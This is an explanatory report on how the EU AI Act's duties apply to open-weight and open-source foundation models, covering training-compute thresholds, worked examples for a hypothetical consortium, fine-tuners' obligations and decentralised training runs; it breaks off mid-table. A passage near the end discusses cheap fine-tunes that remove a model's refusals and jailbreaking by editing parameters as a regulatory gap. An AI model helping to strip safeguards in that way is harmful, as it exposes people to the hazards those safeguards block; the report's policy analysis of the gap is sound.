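# Open-Source Development and Testing of Foundation Models under AI Regulation

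## Open models and the laws that reach them

A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad body of data (text, images, sound) that people can adapt to many different tasks. The same model may power a chat assistant, a translation service and a tool that writes computer code. Some developers keep their models on their own machines and sell access. Others publish them, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run, test, change and share them. Governments have begun to regulate foundation models, mostly through rules suited to companies that supply products to customers, but many open projects do not work that way.

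To build a language model, the most familiar kind, developers first gather text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During *training*, the model predicts the next token, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve similar predictions. This happens trillions of times. The internal numbers are the *weights*, also called parameters, and after training they hold what the model has learned. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model and alter it. The strictest EU duties depend partly on *training compute*, the amount of arithmetic used in training.

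*Fine-tuning* is further, usually much shorter, training on chosen examples, for instance to make a model follow instructions or handle medical vocabulary. *Evaluation* means giving the model tasks and scoring the results, both for ability and for dangerous behaviour. The test questions have to stay out of the training data, because otherwise the model may score well only by having memorised the answers.

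### Open-weight and open-source models

What outsiders can do with a model depends on how much of it the developer publishes. Katie Steen-James, in the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), splits a model into training data, weights, and the code that prepares the data and runs the training. The Initiative is the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes the weights and may withhold everything else. Outsiders can run the model on their own machines and fine-tune it, but they can't trace an odd answer back to the training data. An *open-source* model, by the Initiative's definition, comes with the weights, the training code, and either the data or a detailed account of how the developer built the data. People can then use, study, modify and share the model without asking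 permission.

According to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Meta released the open-weight model Muse Spark Open for programming and agentic work, in which a model carries out tasks in several steps, while keeping a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary.

Apertus, a family of models from a group of Swiss public institutions, is an open-source example. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, released under Apache 2.0, a widely used permissive licence. The developers also published the data, the preparation and training code, intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved partway through training) and evaluation software. The Olmo Team at the American research institute Ai2 published about as much for *Olmo 3* (2025), along with the training logs. Steen-James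 mentions researchers who inserted new information into the training data of an Olmo model and then watched the model memorise or forget it, which they could not have done with the weights alone.

*The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026), a law firm's article on the legal directory Legal 500, points out that "open" model has no single accepted meaning and that rights can differ even between releases of the same model. Lawyers therefore learn very little from a developer's use of the word "open" until they have read the licence.

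### Who does what in an open project

About 130 people from eight institutions put their names to Apertus 1.5, so it is a convenient place to see the division of labour.

Data gatherers collect and clean the data and decide what to leave out. For the first Apertus generation, they removed personal information and respected website owners' requests not to be crawled, even for pages copied before the owner objected. Code contributors write the software for preparing data, training and testing. Much of it builds on earlier public code, as the Apertus training program does. Compute donors supply the machines. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, which helps lead the Apertus project, provided its Alps supercomputer. In other projects, the donor may be a company with no say over the model.

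Evaluators test the model. The Apertus team did some of this by hand before release, covering weapons, offensive hacking, bad health advice and other hazards, and outsiders can keep testing it for as long as copies exist. Fine-tuners train the published weights further and often republish the resulting model under a new name. Hosting platforms store and distribute the files. On Hugging Face, the best known, users must accept an acceptable-use policy before downloading the Apertus models, and the team can then send them updates. Some platforms also run models for paying customers. Four of them carry Muse Spark Open: Hugging Face, Google's and Amazon's cloud services, and the Dutch company Nebius.

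People move between these jobs. A volunteer who repaired one data script may never learn that the model was released, and a fine-tuner may never have had contact with the original developers.

### Models, systems, providers and deployers

An AI law has to define what it covers and who must comply. The European Union's AI Act does this most fully so far, with separate rules for models and for systems.

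A file of weights does nothing until someone adds a program that loads it and a way for people to reach it, such as a chat window. The European Commission, the EU's executive, says in its published answers about the AI Act that a model is an essential component of an AI system but becomes a system only with further components, such as a user interface. The Act calls foundation models *general-purpose AI models*. Osborne (2025), in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, a guide for Linux Foundation Europe, cites a briefing for members of the European Parliament that treats the two terms as synonyms.

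Article 3 of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model" alone. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds that governance frameworks in general rarely define a model, and that the definitions they do give often refer back to the system containing it. The missing definition matters when model makers and system makers have different legal obligations, because someone has to decide where one maker's work ends.

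The main role under the Act is the *provider*, meaning whoever develops a model or system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. In guidelines of November 2026, analysed in the law firm Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026), the Commission interprets a deployer as whoever takes responsibility for the decision to use a system and for how it is used, even without technical control over it. Under this interpretation, a company that leaves all choices about AI to its advertising agency is not a deployer.

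Suppose a laboratory publishes a model, a start-up builds the model into a recruitment tool, and an employer uses the tool to sort applications. The laboratory is the model provider. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, its basic duties are to keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content and, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. The Act exempts some open models from part of this work and adds safety duties for the most capable models, open or not. The start-up is the system provider. It will face much heavier requirements on risk management, data quality and human oversight, because the Act classes recruitment as a high-risk use. The employer is the deployer and is responsible for how it uses the tool.

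One company can occupy more than one of these positions. *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, notes that the model provider and the system provider may be different actors, with obligations at both levels, and a company that builds a chat service on its own model carries both sets.

### Where publication fits badly

All of this works reasonably well when a company sells access to its model. The company knows its customers, can refuse or cut off a user, and can fix the model on its own servers so everyone gets the fix the same day.

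Publishing a model removes most of those means of control. Anyone can get it immediately, in any country where the download works. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 4 September 2026, and the model had already been downloaded about 410,000 times when Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open models, recorded it. The number of people who downloaded it is unknown. If Z.ai found a serious fault, it could publish a corrected version, but it could not make anyone switch. Under the Act, recalling an AI system means getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling its use, and no developer can do any of those things to copies that other people have downloaded.

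Open models are often not sold, but a free release can still fall under the Act, because "placing on the market" covers a first supply "in the course of a commercial activity", paid or unpaid, and the Commission counts a download among the ways of supplying a model. The test is whether the supply is part of a commercial activity, which is awkward to apply to a university or a volunteer group. Open models also often have no customer in the ordinary sense. Developers nearly always license them "as is", with no warranty, indemnity or promise of support, as the Legal 500 article on open models notes. When such a model is part of a commercial product and something goes wrong, the buyer will turn to the product's vendor.

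An open model may have no single owner. The Act's definition of a provider works best where one organisation develops, names and supplies the model, but in an open project three different parties may do these things. Hosting platforms also fit the Act poorly. Its definitions of importers and distributors, the middlemen of ordinary product law, mention only AI systems, so under a literal reading a site that passes on a model's weights is neither.

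*Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), a Stanford HAI paper by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, argues that a rule can treat open and closed developers identically on paper and still burden them unequally. Its example is liability for whatever a model or its derivatives generate. A closed developer can police its users, but an open developer would be liable for what strangers generate after removing the safeguards. For some harms, the paper favors intervening further downstream.

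The argument is strong against liability of that kind but much weaker against the duties that the Act places on ordinary model providers, which mainly concern what the developer itself did. A developer can publish a summary of its training data without controlling later users, and only the people who trained the model can reliably write one. The main difficulty with such duties in an open project is identifying who owes them. Safety duties are a harder case because some require monitoring a model after release. Whether governments should restrict the publication of powerful weights altogether is a separate dispute.

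### When the EU rules apply

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its definitions and its bans on certain practices have applied since 2 February 2025, and the duties of general-purpose model providers since 2 August 2025. The Commission could not fine anyone over the model duties for the first year. Its AI Office began enforcing them on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office also supervises AI systems whose provider made the underlying model, and systems inside the very largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most others.

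Developers who placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The first Apertus models appeared in September 2025, after that cut-off, and their makers published transparency documentation using the Act's template along with the weights.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the EU AI Act's high-risk rules, so some older guides give the wrong dates. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The dates for model providers did not change, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms. In July 2025, the Commission issued guidelines on how it interprets model providers' duties. It bases its enforcement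 on them, but they do not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### The example consortium

A hypothetical project can show how the rules apply. A non-profit foundation coordinates two universities, 300 volunteers and a cloud company that donates the compute. Together, the members gather data, write code, and train and evaluate two models, which they publish one after the other.

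| | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 40 billion | 10 trillion |
| Large model | 400 billion | 20 trillion |

This report calls this hypothetical group the example consortium. Its numbers are plausible. The larger of the first Apertus models had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and the *Artifacts Hub* index includes K2-Horizon, an Apache-licensed model with 375 billion parameters.

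The difference in size affects who can run the models. In a common format each parameter takes two bytes, so the small model is a file of about 80 gigabytes, which a single well-equipped server can run. The large one is about 800 gigabytes, and few volunteers own a machine with enough working memory to hold it. Most people who want the large model will therefore pay someone to run it.

The cloud company donates compute and also sells hosted access to the models. Customers send text to its servers and pay for the answers. Anyone may still download the weights for free. A developer who downloads the small model from a public repository uses the same 40 billion weights as one who rents it from the cloud company, but only the one who rents has a supplier and a contract.

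## Counting training compute to see which EU duties apply

Under the EU's AI Act, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model largely determines whether it counts as a general-purpose model and, if so, whether it is one "with systemic risk", which brings extra safety duties. This arithmetic is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual multiplications and additions a chip performs during training. Totals are written as powers of ten, so 10^23 FLOP is a one followed by 23 zeros, and 10^25 FLOP is a hundred times as much.

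### The lines at 10^23 and 10^25

Under the Act, a general-purpose model must show "significant generality" and do a wide range of different tasks competently. Because developers can't easily check this, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb that a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

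The Commission based its 10^23 FLOP threshold on existing models. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, treats a billion parameters as a sign of generality, so the Commission estimated the training compute of eight unnamed models of very roughly that size. Seven took about 10^23 FLOP or more. An earlier draft had a different figure and included several models below 10^23 FLOP. The Commission decided that these were unrepresentative of what the Act should cover because academic groups and research non-profits had trained them purely for research. That decision benefits very small academic models, but non-profits that train larger models face the same threshold as anyone else.

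The rule of thumb can misclassify models above or below its threshold. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP could be general-purpose.

The higher figure, 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute, is in Article 51 of the Act itself. A model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it finds the model's capabilities or impact equivalent.

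### Whether either figure has changed

The Commission can change the 10^23 threshold by revising its guidelines. Changing the 10^25 threshold takes a delegated act, which is secondary law that the Commission adopts without reopening the Act. Under Article 51, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission "shall" do this when necessary for the threshold to reflect the state of the art, so it has a duty to act but considerable room to decide when a change is needed.

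In July 2025, before the Commission could enforce the rule, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the regulatory news service MLex that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. An internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update and that tens of models were on course to pass 10^25 within months.

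According to Legal 500, the Digital Omnibus also added prohibitions and enforcement tools, but by early December 2026 there was no sign that the EU had changed either compute threshold. A developer close to a threshold should still check the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its legal acts. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* dates the publication of the general-purpose AI guidelines to 18 July 2026, which is probably a mistake, since the Commission issued them on 18 July 2025.

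### Estimating the consortium's two models

For many language models, the European Commission accepts a short approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six comes from the work that each token causes. To predict the next token, the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running total, which makes about two operations per parameter. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. For the example consortium, the sums are:

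- Small model: 6 × (40 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP
- Large model: 6 × (400 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The small model's training compute is 24 times the general-purpose threshold and about a quarter of the 10^25 threshold for presuming systemic risk. The large model's is nearly five times the systemic-risk threshold, but would fall below that threshold if the Commission raised it to 10^26.

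"Training tokens" means tokens processed, so a text used five times in training counts five times. In one of the Commission's eight examples, the developers made 164 passes over 61 billion distinct tokens, which the Commission counted as 10 trillion training tokens.

The formula suits *dense* models, which use every parameter for every token. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, each token passes through only part of the network, so using the full parameter count would overestimate the compute. The developer should instead calculate the operations in one complete pass through the network and multiply by the number of passes.

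A project can also calculate its training compute from hardware records by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Suppose the cloud company lent the consortium 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 28 days. In one of its examples, the Commission uses a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation for this chip. Those figures again give a total of 2.4 × 10^24 operations. Training the large model would take 10,000 of these chips 112 days.

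The Commission allows providers to use any method that, in their best judgement, comes within 30% of the reported figure, provided they write down their assumptions. Neither of the consortium's models is close enough to a threshold for a 30% error to matter. It would matter for a model estimated at 8 × 10^24, because the true total could be just over 10^25.

### What goes into the total

The sums so far cover only *pre-training*, the long first run on a broad body of data. Developers then usually do *post-training*, fine-tuning the model to follow instructions and answer well. They may also use compute to prepare data and run tests.

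How much of this counts depends on the threshold. For a model without systemic risk, the European Commission counts only the compute that directly contributed to updating the parameters. To find out whether a model has passed 10^25, the developer has to add up the *cumulative* compute, which as a general rule includes everything that contributed to the model's capabilities. The Commission gives examples on both sides:

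| Use of compute | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and the provider's own fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developers threw away | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights the developers merge in or start from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour | No |
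| Experiments that only taught the developers something | No |
| Training the larger model from which a smaller one learns | No |
| Training a separate model that scores answers during post-training | No |

*Synthetic data* is training material that a model generates. Suppose the consortium had the small model generate 3 trillion tokens of exercises and kept the best tenth. All 3 trillion tokens count, because the developers had to generate them all to select the best. Generating each token takes only the two operations per parameter for prediction, so this takes 2 × (40 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^12) = 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which adds 10% to the small model's total.

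On a literal reading, publishing the exercises would remove that 10% from the count. The Commission excludes publicly accessible synthetic data because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. An open project that publishes all its data could therefore report less compute than a closed developer that did the same work.

Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher", is harder to classify. If the consortium had made its small model this way, the teacher's 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP would not count toward the student's total. But the Commission also treats whatever a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model for its whole life, and it mentions distillation among the techniques that blur the boundary. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge concludes that smaller variants keep the general-purpose status of the larger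 model they came from. It's less clear whether a distilled student would also inherit the systemic-risk status, and such a project would do well to ask the AI Office. The example consortium avoids the problem by pre-training its models separately.

The single-model approach also means that the consortium can't reset the count by calling its next release version 1.1. If it keeps training the small model, the new compute counts toward the same total. The consortium can use another 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP before that total reaches 10^25, enough to train on roughly 32 trillion more tokens.

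The formula is simple, but an open project needs good records to apply it. If one university does the post-training on its own machines and the other generates the synthetic data, nobody can calculate the total unless both submit their logs. Fine-tuning by outsiders who downloaded the weights does not count toward the consortium's total.

### Notifying the Commission

A provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model passes 10^25 FLOP or it becomes known that the model will. The large model will reach that threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens, a fifth of the way through pre-training. The consortium can't wait until then, because the European Commission expects providers to estimate their cumulative compute before the large pre-training run begins, since allocating that much hardware requires planning.

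So the two weeks probably start when the consortium settles on a 20-trillion-token run and the cloud company commits the chips to it, months before there are any weights to download. A project that meets in public may find it hard to argue for a later date. A provider whose first estimate is below 10^25 still has to track the total. If a developer planned for 9 × 10^24 and then decided on an unusually long post-training run, it would have to notify once it could see that the total would exceed 10^25.

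The notification gives the compute to two significant figures (4.8 × 10^25 in this case) and explains how the provider estimated it, including any approximations. Providers submit it through the secure platform EU SEND, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative and fine the provider, and the safety duties apply retroactively from when the model met the condition.

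### Contesting the classification

A provider may argue in the same notification that its model shouldn't count as one with systemic risk. The most natural argument is that the model isn't among the most advanced, despite its training compute. The provider must supply evidence, such as benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished. The European Commission also strongly advises it to describe the model's size, training data, methods and expected use of tools. The arguments must be strong enough to call the presumption of systemic risk "manifestly" into question.

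The consortium could try to argue that its model is not among the "most advanced". The Commission doesn't tie that term to a fixed level of ability, so a model trained with 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP may fall behind the leading models as other developers' models improve. But the Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, and almost five times is a lot. The consortium would need to show just before release that its model's results are clearly behind those of the leading models.

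The consortium could not get the classification dropped by pointing to its safeguards. If it trained the model to refuse requests for help with weapons, the Commission would treat that as reducing the risk, which is part of the provider's job.

Sending in arguments does not suspend any duties. If the Commission intends to reject them, the provider receives a draft decision, can inspect the file and can respond. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model is treated as having had systemic risk since it met the condition. If it accepts them, the safety duties end on the day the provider learns of the decision. A provider that stops safety work while it waits therefore risks breaching its duties. An acceptance may not be permanent, because the provider has to notify again if the facts behind it change substantially.

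When the Commission has designated a model based on its capabilities or impact, the provider can ask for a reassessment, but only after six months and only with new reasons.

### When someone else trains the model further

Other people will train the published weights on their own data. The Act's recitals accept that fine-tuning can produce a new model, but the Act doesn't say when the person who did the fine-tuning becomes the new model's provider. The European Commission considers them a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. In practice, they are likely to be a provider if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

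The threshold for the small model is therefore 8 × 10^23 FLOP. For a dense model, the modifier only has to compare token counts, because the number of parameters is the same in the original run and the further training and cancels out. The consortium used 10 trillion tokens, so the threshold is about 3.3 trillion.

If the modifier can't be expected to know the original's compute and can't estimate it either, a fixed number replaces the one-third calculation. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the replacement is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Here are three cases on the small model:

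| Further training | Modifier's compute | Line | Provider of the modified model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion tokens, original compute known | 2.4 × 10^20 | 8 × 10^23 | No (0.01% of the original) |
| 500 billion tokens, original compute known | 1.2 × 10^23 | 8 × 10^23 | No (5% of the original) |
| 500 billion tokens, original compute unknown | 1.2 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 | Yes (3.6 times the fallback line) |

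A hospital group that fine-tuned the small model on one billion tokens of medical text, equivalent to thousands of books, would still be far below the threshold. Fine-tuning on 500 billion tokens would take more than the 10^23 FLOP that marks a model trained from scratch as general-purpose, but it would add only 5% to the small model's training compute.

In the last row, the training is unchanged. The modifier becomes a provider because the original developer withheld a figure, which seems unfair to the modifier. The fallback threshold is also stricter for larger models, because the parameter count no longer cancels out. It is about 139 billion tokens for a 40-billion-parameter model and 1.4 trillion for a 4-billion-parameter model.

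A modifier in this position should try hard to estimate the original training compute before accepting the fallback. Anyone with the weights can count the parameters, so only the number of tokens is missing. For a run of 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP to stay under a third of the original compute, the original training must have used more than 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1.5 trillion tokens. That is a small amount for a model of this size, and the larger of the first Apertus models was trained on ten times as many. A modifier with some evidence that the original training passed 1.5 trillion tokens doesn't need the exact figure. The consortium can make the estimate unnecessary by publishing its parameter and token counts with the weights.

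For a model with systemic risk, the fallback threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP. Before the final guidelines came out, the law firm Pinsent Masons described that figure as the general threshold for modified systemic-risk models. The change helps people who modify the large model, because they can now use up to 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly five times as much, if they know the original's compute. Anyone who exceeds the limit becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk and must notify the Commission and take on the safety duties.

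Otherwise the new provider's duties cover only the change. It must document the modification, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. A modifier outside the EU also needs a representative there, unless the open-source exemption applies. Someone who trains the small model further purely as a private experiment, and never places the result on the market, does not meet the general definition of a provider and so has no model duties.

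When someone substantially modifies an older model whose developer still has until August 2027 to comply, it is unclear how the modifier should meet its duties in the meantime, according to *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025), a guide by compliance professionals.

### Cheap changes with large effects

Endal and colleagues object that a compute threshold, which measures only the amount of training, may miss modifications that take little compute but substantially alter a model's behaviour and risks. They cite a classification by Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg, who count fine-tuning, distillation, changes to the core architecture and jailbreaking (getting a model past its safeguards) by manipulating the parameters as substantial modifications. Hacker and Holweg's test is whether the behaviour or the risk has changed, however little compute the change took.

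The first row of the table provides a comparison. A fine-tune on 1 billion tokens uses a ten-thousandth of the original compute. Even if its purpose was to stop the small model from refusing harmful requests, it would fall about 3.3 trillion tokens short of the threshold.

EU product law already treats a product as new only after important changes, and the European Commission sees no need to make every fine-tuner a provider. When a modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, the Commission expects the model to change significantly and to involve enough new data to justify a copyright policy and training summary. It made the threshold relative so that people working on small models would face the same test as those working on large ones. It admits that few modifications currently reach the threshold and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. In its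 published answers about the guidelines, it adds that the high threshold lets most developers build on existing models without an excessive burden.

These are good reasons for an ordinary model. If the Commission made the person who removed the small model's refusals a provider, that person would have to adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of 1 billion tokens of training data and, if the open-source exemption didn't apply, write some documentation. The model would be just as dangerous as before. Lowering the threshold would mostly create paperwork for the hospital group and thousands of harmless fine-tuners like it.

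The objection is much stronger for the large model, because its provider has substantial safety duties. Someone could remove the model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP and take on none of those duties. The Commission shifts the duties to the modifier when a modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large change will affect the risk. By implication, the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications. The consortium therefore has to assess the risk of a model that anyone can download on the assumption that some users will remove its safeguards.

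The one-third figure is only indicative. The test is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk changed significantly, so the Commission could treat someone as a new provider if their modification used little compute but changed the model drastically. It's hard to say how likely that is. The Commission explains with examples how the 10^23 figure can misclassify a model, but it doesn't do the same for the one-third figure. A fine-tuner whose compute is far below a third can be fairly confident, but not certain, of not being a provider.

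There also seems to be a gap just under 10^25 FLOP. If a company takes an open model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and trains it further with 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, because compute used for existing weights counts towards a model built from them. That is over the systemic-risk threshold. But the company added only 22% of the original compute, so it is not a provider under the one-third rule, and the original developer isn't responsible for another company's training run. Based on compute alone, nobody has to notify the Commission, which would have to fall back on the general test or designate the model itself.

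Given the uncertainty, Endal and colleagues describe two approaches for a business. The cautious one is to treat any adaptation as a possible trigger for provider duties and keep records of it. The other is to assume those duties only when the change clearly alters the model's behaviour, generality or risk, or passes the compute threshold, and to have a justification ready. One company in their guide sells chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and changes only the instructions and the documents the model can look up. It concluded that it was not a model provider but kept technical documentation anyway, since its developers needed most of it for their own work. The consortium's fine-tuners could do the same with very little effort by including a note with the release that states what data they used, how many tokens they trained on and what they were trying to change.

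## Deciding who is responsible when many people build a model

The compute count shows which duties apply to a model, but not who must carry them out. The Act gives most of them to the provider, and the example consortium has 304 possible providers: a foundation, two universities, a cloud company and 300 volunteers.

### Taking the definition apart

Under Article 3 of the Act, a provider can be "a natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body". A lone programmer, a university or a ministry can therefore be a provider.

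The provider must have developed the model or had someone else develop it. If a ministry paid the consortium to build the small model and released it as the ministry's own, the ministry would have the provider's duties, even if none of its staff had seen the training code.

The provider must also be the first to supply the model on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. The European Commission counts a model as placed on the market when it is first offered for download, through an API (an interface that lets other people's programs use the model), or inside a chatbot or phone app. Internal use can count too, if it is essential to a service for outsiders or affects people's rights. If a university in the consortium used the unreleased small model to rank applicants, it might place the model on the market before anyone had downloaded it.

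Finally, the provider supplies the model under its own name or trademark. Charging for it makes no difference.

Suppose the foundation uploads the small model to Hugging Face from its own account and under its own name, as part of a commercial activity. The conditions then work out like this:

| Member | Helped develop the model? | First to supply it? | Under its own name? | Provider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
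| Foundation | Yes, as coordinator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Universities | Yes | No | No | No |
| Volunteers | Yes | No | No | No |
| Cloud company | Arguably, by lending chips | No, if it starts selling access after the upload | No, if it sells access to "the foundation's model" | No |

The cloud company's row depends on whether the consortium's upload comes before the company opens its paid service. If the service opened first, even by an evening, the company would make the first supply. Whether that made it the provider would depend on whether lending chips counts as developing a model, and on whose behalf the company was acting. The Commission gives no example of this case, but the consortium can avoid the problem by uploading first.

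### Joint projects and groups with no legal entity

Under the European Commission's guidelines, when a collaborative or consortium has different people or organisations develop a model for it and then places that model on the market, the provider is usually the coordinator. The provider may instead be the collaborative or consortium itself, and the Commission says this should be assessed case by case.

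The foundation looks like a coordinator, but the Commission doesn't define the term. The case would be weaker if the foundation only organised meetings while the universities ran the training and kept the files. The Commission says control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding whether the original provider or somebody else has modified a model, and that seems a sensible guide here too. The most likely coordinator is whoever decides what goes into the training run, controls the publishing account and can take the files down.

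Without a foundation, the 300 volunteers might organise themselves on a chat server and have one member upload the model. The term "other body" may be broad enough to include an unincorporated group, but such a group often has no bank account, no address and nobody with authority to answer the AI Office's letters, so in practice the office would probably look for an individual. The volunteer who uploaded the model resembles the developer in the Commission's simplest example, though she did perhaps a three-hundredth of the work. The volunteer who ran the meetings looks more like a coordinator, but may never have had the password needed to upload the model. The guidelines leave open whether members can share the duties, and whether someone who never agreed to coordinate can be held responsible for all of them.

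Many volunteer groups won't have to decide who is responsible. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide published on Hugging Face, quotes the Commission's general handbook on product law, under which occasional supplies by hobbyists and charities are in principle not commercial. This should reassure a group that releases one model, but it is less help to a group that publishes regularly, because regularity is one of the handbook's criteria for commercial activity.

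### Contributors and hosting platforms

People who only gather data, write code, run evaluations or lend chips do not place the model on the market, so they have no provider duties under the AI Act, even if they are paid. They can still be liable under other laws, because the Commission's guidelines apply only to the Act. For example, if a university copied pirated books into the training data, the publishers could sue it for copyright infringement.

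The Act can also affect contributors whose work ends up in a high-risk system. Under Article 25(4), a supplier of tools, services or components for such a system must agree in writing with the system's provider what information and technical help it will give. Osborne notes that suppliers who release their tools or components under an open licence are exempt, although the exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models. So a volunteer whose openly licensed data-cleaning tool ends up in a recruitment product has no obligations to the product's maker under this article. If the cloud company rents the small model to the same maker, it would need a written agreement once the high-risk rules start in December 2027, because a paid hosting service is not an open-source release.

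Even for an open model, the foundation must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, but the people who know what is in the data have no obligations to the AI Office. If a university loses the logs of its web crawl, the foundation can't write an adequate summary.

According to the Commission, if A develops a model and uploads it to a repository that C hosts, A is the provider. Hugging Face therefore has no provider duties for models that other people upload to it. This protects a platform only as a host. A platform that offers someone else's model through a chat window under its own brand supplies an AI system.

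### Keeping a model out of the EU

The Act applies to providers wherever they are based. If the foundation were in Toronto and published the small model on a hub that serves Europe, it would still be supplying the EU market. It would also need a representative in the EU unless the open-source exemption applied.

The foundation could also give the model only to a Canadian company, which builds it into a translation app and sells the app in Spain. The European Commission considers the model to be on the EU market once the app is, and treats the foundation as the model's provider even though it never dealt with anyone in Europe. The foundation can prevent this by excluding distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use inside products meant for the EU. The Canadian company then becomes the model's provider and would have to summarise training data it did not collect,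 so a careful company would ask for the data records before building on the model.

The Commission gives no example of a clear and unequivocal exclusion. A sentence in the model's description would be weak evidence of one if people in the EU could still download the model. A licence term backed by blocked downloads would be much stronger. But a model with a territorial ban doesn't meet the Commission's definition of open source, which requires that anyone be free to obtain and use the model, with narrow exceptions for things like attribution and safety. The Canadian company would then be the provider of a model without an open licence and would have to produce the full documentation. An open project that excludes the EU to avoid paperwork therefore leaves the people who build on its work with more paperwork than the project would have had.

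### Who would answer for real models

BigScience, a research workshop that ran in 2021 and 2022, developed BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters. Hugging Face coordinated the workshop, which involved more than a thousand researchers and trained the model on a French public supercomputer. BLOOM was released in July 2022 on Hugging Face's platform under BigScience's name. Training on about 366 billion tokens took roughly 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the threshold for a general-purpose model.

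The Act was still a proposal then, so nobody had to name a provider. If the AI Office asked today, the Commission's usual answer would be Hugging Face, because it coordinated the project, not because it hosts the files. Hugging Face could reasonably argue that the model is exempt, since the Act excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Even without that exemption, it would have until August 2027 to comply, and most of the people who assembled the data will have moved on to other work long before then.

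More recent projects spread the training itself over many owners' machines. In ordinary training, thousands of chips in one building exchange results at every step. That would be far too slow over the internet, so participants exchange less, and less often. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Each trained its own copy of the model for 30 steps, then uploaded a summary of the changes, compressed more than 146-fold. Anyone with the hardware could join without approval and earn rewards through Bittensor, a blockchain network. The paper compares its model with INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience, which accepted only approved participants.

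In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) used mostly consumer graphics cards. They split a model called Pluralis-8B into seven parts, and each contributor's machine held only one. Over 40 days, 330 machines took part, joining a total of 669 times and leaving 607 times.

The formula from the Commission's guidelines gives a rough estimate of the compute for each run:

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Who could join | Name on the account or project |
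|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10^22 | Approved participants | PrimeIntellect |
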